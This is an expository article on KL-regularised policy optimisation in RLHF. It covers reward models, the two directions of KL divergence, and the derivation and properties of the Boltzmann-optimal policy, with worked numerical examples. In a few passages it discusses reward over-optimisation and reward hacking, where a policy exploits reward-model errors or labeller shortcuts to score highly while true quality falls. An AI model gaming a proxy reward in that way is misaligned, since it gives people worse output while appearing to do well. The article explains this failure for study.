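# KL-Regularised Policy Optimisation in RLHF and the Boltzmann-Optimal Policy

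## The parts of an RLHF training run

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its responses higher. The method suits tasks where good output is hard to specify but easy to recognise, such as writing a faithful summary.

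The predicted score is only an estimate of what people want, and training on it alone tends to go wrong. The usual remedy is to add a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the starting model. This distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the method is called KL-regularised policy optimisation. The penalised problem has an exact solution, called the Boltzmann-optimal policy, which is the starting model's distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

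### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For a language model the situation is a prompt $x$, the action is a response $y$, and the policy is the distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, so the probability of a response is a product:

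$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the response tokens before it.

Computing the probability of a given response takes a single pass through the network, but listing the probabilities of all possible responses is infeasible. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In the paper's simplest tasks, the model continued a passage by 24 tokens, which allows more than $10^{112}$ continuations of each passage. An RLHF run therefore works from sampled responses.

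Some papers treat the whole response as one action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does this in training InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The model receives a prompt and produces a response, and the episode ends. Other papers, such as *DéjàQ* (2026), treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Both descriptions fit the same objective, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

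### From demonstrations to a reward model

The InstructGPT run began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The later stages started from the resulting SFT model.

Next came the comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. To turn the pairs into a score, the team fitted a reward model $r(x,y)$, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

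$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The model predicts an even split when the two scores are equal. It predicts that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applies the model to short clips of an agent's behaviour and compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Fitting the model means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

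Only differences in score enter this loss, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled their scores to a variance of one. Scale matters later, because the penalty is weighed against the reward in the same units.

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted those groups' choices with 72% accuracy and the choices of a fifth, unseen group with 70%. This is close to the best accuracy that labels this noisy allow, but the models still get more than a quarter of comparisons wrong.

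The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and responds to fresh prompts without human labels (about 31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

### The objective and the reason for its penalty

The quantity that this last stage maximises is

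$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi$ the policy in training, $r$ the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, usually the SFT model with its weights frozen. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward needed to offset one unit of KL. For a single response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the penalised reward is $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a training program can apply the penalty token by token, as in InstructGPT, even though the reward model scores only complete responses. The penalised reward depends on the policy itself, so it changes during training.

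The penalty is needed because the reward model's score is only a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality people want. The reward model was trained on a limited range of responses. As training raises the score, the policy's responses move outside that range, and more of the gain comes from the reward model's mistakes. Over-optimisation is the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues observed this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). As they optimised harder, labellers at first liked the summaries more and then liked them less. Labels can also be a poor proxy. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise news with a KL penalty, and it copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. Labellers still chose its summaries over human-written ones for 84% of articles. The researchers suspected that labellers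 were checking for copied text as a quick way to do the job.

### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log p(y) - \log q(y)\big]$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

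Take a prompt with two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The reverse KL, the one in the objective, averages over the policy's own samples:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = 0.9 \log \tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log \tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

The forward KL averages over the reference's samples:

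$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = 0.5 \log \tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log \tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

If the policy gives "no" zero probability, the forward KL is infinite, while the reverse KL is only $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats.

Reverse KL is thus large when the policy often produces responses that the reference would hardly ever give. Each time the policy draws a response to which it assigns probability 0.5 and the reference assigns 0.001, the log-ratio is about 6.2 nats. Reverse KL increases comparatively little when the policy neglects responses that the reference often gives. Forward KL is large in that case, and increases fairly little when the policy adds responses that the reference rarely gives. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training that supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, with the demonstration data in place of the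 reference, and the penalised reinforcement learning stage minimises a reverse KL.

The example also shows what $\beta$ does. Suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the objective is 0.50 for the reference policy, 0.53 for the 0.9 policy and 0.31 for a policy that always answers "yes". With $\beta = 0.1$, the values are 0.50, 0.86 and 0.93, so always answering "yes" scores highest of the three.

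Real runs reach a much higher KL than this because the log-ratios of many tokens add up. For a task that rewarded cheerful text, Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats over 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token. If a text has a log-ratio of 10, the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference to produce it.

### Three policies in one training loop

A training run uses three versions of the language model at once, and papers do not always specify which one a formula refers to.

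| Policy | Symbol | What it does | When its weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in training | $\pi_\theta$ | Receives the gradient updates | At every update |
| Sampling policy | $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ | Produced the current batch of responses | At every new batch |
| Reference policy | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Anchors the KL penalty | Never, or rarely |

In an InstructGPT-style run, the policy in training $\pi_\theta$, the sampling policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ start out identical. Generating text is slow, so training makes more than one update from each batch. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over every batch of 512 or 1,024 responses, so by the fourth pass the policy in training had already moved away from the one that generated the responses. The ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ corrects for that mismatch, and methods such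 as PPO restrain it so that no single update goes too far. The KL penalty uses the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which tracks how far the policy has drifted from the reference over the entire run. This drift can be large even if the policy stays very close to its sampling policy at every step.

All three policies appear in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Training samples a group of responses from the old policy, updates the current policy, and penalises divergence from the reference policy with a coefficient of 0.001. For the variant DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the team replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each replacement resets the measured KL to zero, so a low KL late in such a run does not show that the model has stayed near its starting point.

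### History of the penalised objective

The objective comes from control theory, the study of steering a system at the least cost. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) considers a system that moves randomly between states unless controlled. A controller can change the transition probabilities, at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the changed and original ones. With this cost, the best control has a closed form, in which each original probability is multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the future cost of the next state. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) applies the same cost to whole trajectories, calls the solution a Boltzmann distribution, and recovers Kappen's 2005 path-integral control as a special case. If the uncontrolled system is the reference model and the cost is negative reward,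 this is the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to sequence generation. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, froze a copy of it, and used reinforcement learning to make a second copy obey rules of music theory while staying close to the frozen one. They did the same for strings that encode molecules. They wanted the KL penalty because their reward was hand-written, and such rewards "cannot be fully trusted". They also recognised that a bonus for output to which the frozen copy assigns high probability would still leave a deterministic policy as the best one. The KL divergence also contains an entropy term, which keeps the best policy random.

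Ziegler and colleagues then replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model fitted to human choices. The KL term acted as an entropy bonus and kept the policy where the reward model was still valid. In the style tasks, it was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only the style. Their summarisation runs mostly used plain GPT-2 as the reference. Stiennon and colleagues instead used a model already fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts, and collected comparisons in large batches rather than continuously. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summarisation to general instruction following. They also added a bonus for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text,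 because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks.

### Rewards from a checker

The reward model is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed positive number if the response is correct and zero if it is not, so the reward no longer depends on preference pairs or the Bradley–Terry model. It can be used for mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks that come with tests.

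There is less agreement on whether to keep the penalty. *DéjàQ* writes the RLVR objective with a reward of 0 or 1 and the $\beta$ term, while *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) writes only the expected reward. The argument for dropping the term is that a checker makes fewer mistakes for the policy to exploit. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the R1-Zero project from its first report, DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards because it had found that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. But a checker that reads only the final answer doesn't measure whether the rest of the response is readable, and the reference model still carries information about readability that the reward lacks.

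Even so, practitioners have moved towards dropping the KL penalty. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models omitted it to speed up learning, and that GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models from 2026, were trained without it. These models act through long sequences of tool calls, and in such runs the more pressing problem is a growing mismatch between the policy being trained and the policy that generates the samples. The newer recipes therefore limit that mismatch rather than the distance to the reference policy.

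## Deriving the optimal policy under a KL penalty

A few lines of calculus give the exact maximum of the penalised objective. The objective is an average over prompts. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, its distribution for one prompt does not restrict its distribution for another, so we can maximise the objective separately for each prompt.

### Solving with a Lagrange multiplier

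Fix a prompt $x$. The unknowns are the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$, which must sum to one. Attaching a multiplier $\nu$ to that constraint gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;+\; \nu\Big(1 - \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big)$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

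$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta - \nu = 0$$

Solving for the probability gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ times the factor $e^{-1-\nu/\beta}$. That factor is the same for every response, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

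This is the Boltzmann-optimal policy, and $Z(x)$ is its partition function. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it this way and lists the conditions: $\beta$ is positive, the reward is bounded above, and the policy gives positive probability only to responses that the reference can also produce. The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so the maximum is unique.

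The zero-derivative condition requires the penalised reward, $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, to have the same value, $\beta \log Z(x)$, for every response to a prompt $x$. If the penalised rewards of sampled responses to one prompt still differ widely, training has not reached $\pi^*$.

### A second proof that covers every other policy

The formula for $\pi^*$ can be turned round to express the reward as $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$ gives

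$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser. This proof needs no calculus and also gives the objective value of every suboptimal policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) obtains the optimum from the Donsker–Varadhan representation, a result in probability theory that is essentially the same identity.

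The identity matters most for real models, because a neural network cannot represent every distribution over responses and shares its weights between prompts. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that maximising $J$ over any restricted set of policies is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ over that set. Training is therefore a reverse-KL projection, meaning a search for the representable policy with the smallest reverse KL to $\pi^*$, averaged over prompts. The best representable policy can still be a poor copy of $\pi^*$, and reverse KL penalises a policy only lightly for omitting some of the good responses.

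A training program can rarely compute this distance to $\pi^*$, because it involves $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses.

The identity also shows that a policy $k$ nats from $\pi^*$ has an objective value only $\beta k$ below the optimum, so very different policies can have similar values when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.001$, the coefficient used for DeepSeek-R1, a policy 10 nats from $\pi^*$ is only 0.01 below the optimum. Noise in the estimated reward can easily hide a gap of that size, so a run may appear to have converged while its policy is still far from $\pi^*$.

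### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 4. The reference's favourite response is the worst, and the best response appears once in twenty draws. With $\beta = 1$, the reweighted values are

$$0.5 \times e^0 = 0.500, \quad 0.3 \times e^1 \approx 0.815, \quad 0.15 \times e^2 \approx 1.108, \quad 0.05 \times e^4 \approx 2.730$$

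They sum to $Z \approx 5.154$, and dividing by $Z$ gives the probabilities. The table compares three values of $\beta$.

| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 4 | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective $\beta \log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.80 | 0 | – |
| $\pi^*$, $\beta = 2$ | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.230 | 0.209 | 1.57 | 0.21 | 1.14 |
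| $\pi^*$, $\beta = 1$ | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.215 | 0.530 | 2.71 | 1.07 | 1.64 |
| $\pi^*$, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.932 | 3.84 | 2.61 | 2.54 |

With $\beta = 1$, a policy that always gives the best response has an expected reward of 4 and a KL penalty of $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3.00$, so its objective value is 1.00. The identity gives the same value, since the policy's KL from $\pi^*$ is $\log(1/0.530) \approx 0.64$ and $1.64 - 0.64 = 1.00$. The reference policy scores 0.80, so both it and the greedy policy are well below the optimum of 1.64.

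Comparing two responses removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Under the reference policy, the fourth response is a third as likely as the third. Its reward is 2 higher, so with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy multiplies this ratio by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, making the fourth response about 2.5 times as likely as the third. The normalising constant cancels in the ratio, and methods that fit a policy directly to preferences rely on this cancellation.

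Estimating $Z$ is hard even in this small problem. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over draws from the reference. With $\beta = 0.5$, the fourth response contributes 149 of the total of 160. Ten draws miss that response 60% of the time, and when they do, the estimate is at most 55.

### A penalty and a hard budget give the same policies

One can also constrain the KL instead of penalising it, by maximising the expected reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \Delta$. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the solution is again the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward, with the strength of the reweighting set so that the KL equals $\Delta$. The Lagrange multiplier on this constraint corresponds to $\beta$.

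One direction follows because $\pi^*$ maximises $J$. Suppose $\pi^*$ for some $\beta$ has a KL of exactly $\Delta$. Any policy with more expected reward and no more KL would have a higher $J$, which is impossible. So $\pi^*$ also maximises expected reward among policies with a KL of at most $\Delta$.

For the other direction, we need to show that each budget corresponds to some $\beta$. Let $\lambda = 1/\beta$. The first derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\lambda$ is the mean reward under $\pi^*$, and the second is the variance of that reward. The KL of $\pi^*$ from the reference is $\lambda$ times the mean reward, minus $\log Z$, so its derivative is $\lambda$ times the variance. The variance is positive unless all rewards are equal, so lowering $\beta$ always raises both the mean reward and the KL. Dymetman shows that for bounded rewards, any one of $\beta$, mean reward and KL determines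 the other two. In the four-response example, a budget of 0.5 nats corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.41$ and gives a mean reward of 2.04.

The same derivatives show that a small increase in KL along the family of optimal policies raises the mean reward by $\beta$ per nat. The average rates in the table are consistent with this, since each lies between the $\beta$ values at the ends of its interval. Between $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the reward rises by 1.13 for 0.85 nats, or 1.33 per nat. Between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it rises by 1.14 for 1.54 nats, or 0.74 per nat.

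A KL budget also limits how different two good policies can be. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within the budget and its expected reward is within $\delta$ of the best possible, its KL from $\pi^*$ is at most $\delta/\beta$. In the example, any policy that stays within a budget of 1.07 nats and has a mean reward of at least 2.61 is within 0.1 nats of the $\beta = 1$ optimum. Two algorithms that both come close to the best trade-off between reward and KL must therefore produce similar policies, even if their updates differ.

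A KL penalty and a KL budget still behave differently in practice. Doubling every reward changes the optimal policy for a fixed $\beta$ but not for a fixed budget. A single $\beta$ matches a single budget on the average KL, and the policy uses more of that budget on prompts where rewards vary a lot. A separate budget for each prompt, as in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026), generally implies a different $\beta$ for each. The equivalence also requires the budget to bind. If all responses to a prompt have the same reward, no budget binds, and every policy within the budget is equally good.

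Notation varies between papers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses a penalty of $\frac{1}{\beta}$ times the KL, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) likewise has $e^{\beta r}$ in the optimal policy. In both, a larger $\beta$ means a weaker pull towards the reference policy.

### Large and small β

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the optimum is approximately

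$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \approx \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big(1 + \frac{r(x,y) - \bar r(x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the reference's mean reward. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the reward under the reference. The mean reward then rises by about $\sigma^2/\beta$, while the KL is only about $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. In the example $\sigma^2 = 1.06$. At $\beta = 10$ the approximations are 0.106 and 0.0053, and the exact values are 0.115 and 0.0059.

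Small departures from the reference thus gain the most reward per unit of KL, with a total gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This relation is exact at every $\beta$ if rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution. If the reference's responses all earn nearly the same reward, $\sigma$ is small and a small KL can add little reward.

Dymetman proves that, if some responses attain the maximum reward, $\pi^*$ approaches the reference policy conditioned on those responses as $\beta$ falls towards zero. Its KL from the reference approaches minus the logarithm of their total reference probability. In the example, the limiting policy always gives the fourth response, at a KL of $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.00$ nats. Allowing a larger KL would not increase the expected reward.

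When responses tie for the highest reward, letting $\beta$ approach zero gives a different result from dropping the penalty. Suppose the third response also earned 4. As $\beta$ shrinks, $\pi^*$ approaches probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for the third and fourth responses, which preserves their ratio in the reference, and the KL approaches 1.61 nats. With $\beta$ exactly zero, every mixture of the two is optimal, including one that never gives the third. This difference matters most when rewards come from a checker that scores all correct answers equally.

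The reward and $\beta$ enter the formula only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward. A value of $\beta$ from another run is therefore of little use unless the two runs' rewards have a similar scale.

### Constants in the reward and zeros in the reference

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies both $e^{r/\beta}$ and $Z$ by $e^{c/\beta}$, so $\pi^*$ does not change. This holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The arbitrary constant in a Bradley–Terry reward model therefore has no effect on the optimal policy. However, adding $c$ shifts $J$ by $c$, so comparing the objectives of runs with different reward models is uninformative.

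A response with zero reference probability has zero probability under $\pi^*$, however high its reward, because any policy that gave it positive probability would have infinite KL divergence from the reference. So $\pi^*$ can only redistribute probability among responses that the reference can already give.

In practice this restriction is weak. A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so exact zeros appear only if someone truncates the distribution, for instance by discarding unlikely tokens. Even a very small reference probability may not keep a response rare under $\pi^*$. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 2 points above all the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, its weight relative to the others grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and $\pi^*$ gives it 99.8% of the probability. The penalty for always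 producing it is $0.1 \times 13.8 = 1.38$, less than the 2 points gained.

If those 2 points are a reward-model error, the exact optimal policy puts almost all its probability on a response that the reward model overrates. A training run with limited sampling might still stop far from this optimum, because a policy near the reference would need about a million samples to come across that response.

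### The optimal policy token by token

To generate text from $\pi^*$, a model needs the optimal probability of each next token. Let a state $s$ be the prompt and the tokens so far, and let $sa$ be the same text with token $a$ added. Give each complete response the value $V = r(x,y)$ and work backwards:

$$V(s) = \beta \log Z(s), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{V(sa)/\beta}$$

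This $V$ is the soft value. It is the highest penalised reward obtainable from that state onwards. For each next token, the problem has the same form as the one for whole responses, with $V(sa)$ in place of the reward, so the solution has the same form too:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(V(sa) - V(s))/\beta}$$

Multiplying these probabilities along a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - V(x))/\beta}$. Since $V(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$, this is the same response-level optimum as before.

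Suppose the four responses are two-token strings that start with A for rewards 0 and 1 and with B for rewards 2 and 4. The reference chooses B with probability 0.2 and, after B, chooses the continuation with reward 4 with probability 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, the soft values are 1.64 at the start, 0.50 after A and 2.95 after B. The optimal policy therefore chooses B with probability $0.2 \times e^{2.95-1.64} \approx 0.74$ and then the reward-4 continuation with probability $0.25 \times e^{4-2.95} \approx 0.71$. The product is 0.53, which matches the probability of that response in the table. The log-ratios of the two tokens are 1.31 and 1.05, so the choice of B accounts for somewhat more than half of the response's total log-ratio.

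Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use the same recursion but include $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in a soft Q-value, the value of taking a given token. The optimal policy is then a softmax of Q-values, just as a language model's output is a softmax of its raw scores. They conclude that any language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward. They also generalise the result that adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The same holds for adding $\Phi(sa) - \Phi(s)$ to each token's reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the text that is zero for complete responses, because the intermediate terms cancel over the response. A designer can therefore give reward earlier in the response.

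Computing soft values exactly requires considering every possible continuation. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* treats a simpler model in which each token depends only on the previous one, and the backward recursion becomes repeated multiplication by a small matrix. This approach is impractical for a real language model because there are too many prefixes.

The soft value also differs from the ordinary expected reward. In the example, the reference policy's continuations earn 0.375 on average after A and 2.5 after B. Reweighting the first token by those averages gives B a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.74. The error shrinks as $\beta$ grows, and at $\beta = 10$ the two probabilities agree to within 0.001. Ollivier (2025) proves more generally in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* that, for large $\beta$, reweighting actions by the reference policy's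 expected future rewards is optimal up to an error of order $1/\beta^2$ in the objective. At smaller $\beta$, the distinction matters for algorithms that set a target for each token. Zhang (2026) shows in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that targets built from ordinary advantages multiply to the response-level optimum only if their accumulated normalising constants are the same for all responses. Targets built from soft values recover that optimum.

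This recursion assumes that the chosen token fully determines the next state, which is true of plain text but not of an agent whose tools return unpredictable results. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that reweighting whole trajectories in that setting treats lucky outcomes as if the agent could choose them. Suppose a tool call yields a reward of 4 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, while a direct answer yields 1. With $\beta = 1$, the reweighted value of the call is $\log(0.9 + 0.1e^4) \approx 1.85$, higher than the direct answer's, although the call's average reward is only 0.4. Levine's correction holds the environment's probabilities fixed and averages $V$ over the tool's possible results before exponentiating.

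### The optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the shape of Bayes' rule, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood and $Z$ as the normalising constant. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this is the better way to understand RLHF. They build on the framework that Levine reviews, which introduces a yes-or-no variable $O$ meaning "this response is optimal" and sets

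$$P(O = 1 \mid x, y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Conditioning the reference on $O = 1$ gives $\pi^*$. A probability cannot exceed one, so the reward must not be positive. Levine notes that subtracting the maximum reward meets this requirement, and the subtraction leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged.

Subtracting the maximum reward turns the Bayesian update into a sampling procedure that draws responses from the reference and keeps each with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$. The kept responses are exact samples from $\pi^*$. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the four acceptance probabilities are about 0.018, 0.050, 0.135 and 1, and the procedure keeps 9.4% of draws. The acceptance rate can never exceed $e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, so for an optimum 10 nats from the reference the procedure keeps fewer than one draw in 22,000, which is a reason to train a policy instead.

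Training then becomes variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of simpler distributions. For any policy, $J(\pi)/\beta$ is a lower bound on $\log Z$, the log probability that a draw from the reference is "optimal". The gap is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, by the identity from the second proof.

Korbak and colleagues draw two conclusions from this reading. First, the KL term does more than protect against reward errors, because even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, the term makes the target a whole distribution that keeps some of the reference's variety. Second, choosing the target is separate from choosing how to approximate it. A bad result may mean that $\pi^*$ was the wrong target or that training did not get close to it, and the two problems need different fixes. Training is also only one way to approximate the target. *Universal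 Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* studies a method that draws several responses from the reference and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, leaving the weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues analyse the simpler method of drawing $N$ responses and returning the one with the highest reward. They prove that, for long responses, this method approaches the optimal policy for a KL budget of $\log N$ nats, under the simplifying assumptions that tokens are independent and their rewards add up.

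Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning language models. The mathematics does not settle this, because maximising $J$ is the same problem under either description. The Bayesian description is more helpful for choosing a different target or divergence, while the reinforcement learning one is more helpful for assigning credit across a long series of actions.

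In a 2026 restatement, Fan more cautiously calls $e^{r/\beta}$ a pseudo-likelihood and $\pi^*$ a Gibbs posterior, which is a generalised posterior that uses a score in place of a probability model of the data. Fan also applies this scheme to supervised fine-tuning and to learning from examples in the prompt, and notes that practical RLHF algorithms need not attain $\pi^*$.

The caution is justified because Bayes' rule does not determine $\beta$. An ordinary likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose and has no free exponent. Here someone must choose how strongly a point of reward counts as evidence, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on such settings. They also note that it had yet to explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL in an RLHF experiment by Bai and colleagues. The large-$\beta$ expansion gives this square-root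 relationship for optimal policies close to the reference, but a policy partway through training may not be optimal.

A more serious omission concerns uncertainty. In the example, $\pi^*$ with $\beta = 1$ gives the fourth response a probability of 0.53, but this is not a 53% belief that the response is best, since its reward is already known to be the highest. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object more generally that such posteriors need not track what an agent knows. In their test problem, one action has a reward of 1, another has a reward of either 2 or −2 with equal probability, and all the rest have rewards slightly below 1. The second action's reward is fixed but unknown to the agent, so a sensible agent tries it once to find out. A Boltzmann policy uses only that action's average reward, which is 0. With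 100 actions and a temperature of 1, it picks the action about 0.4% of the time.

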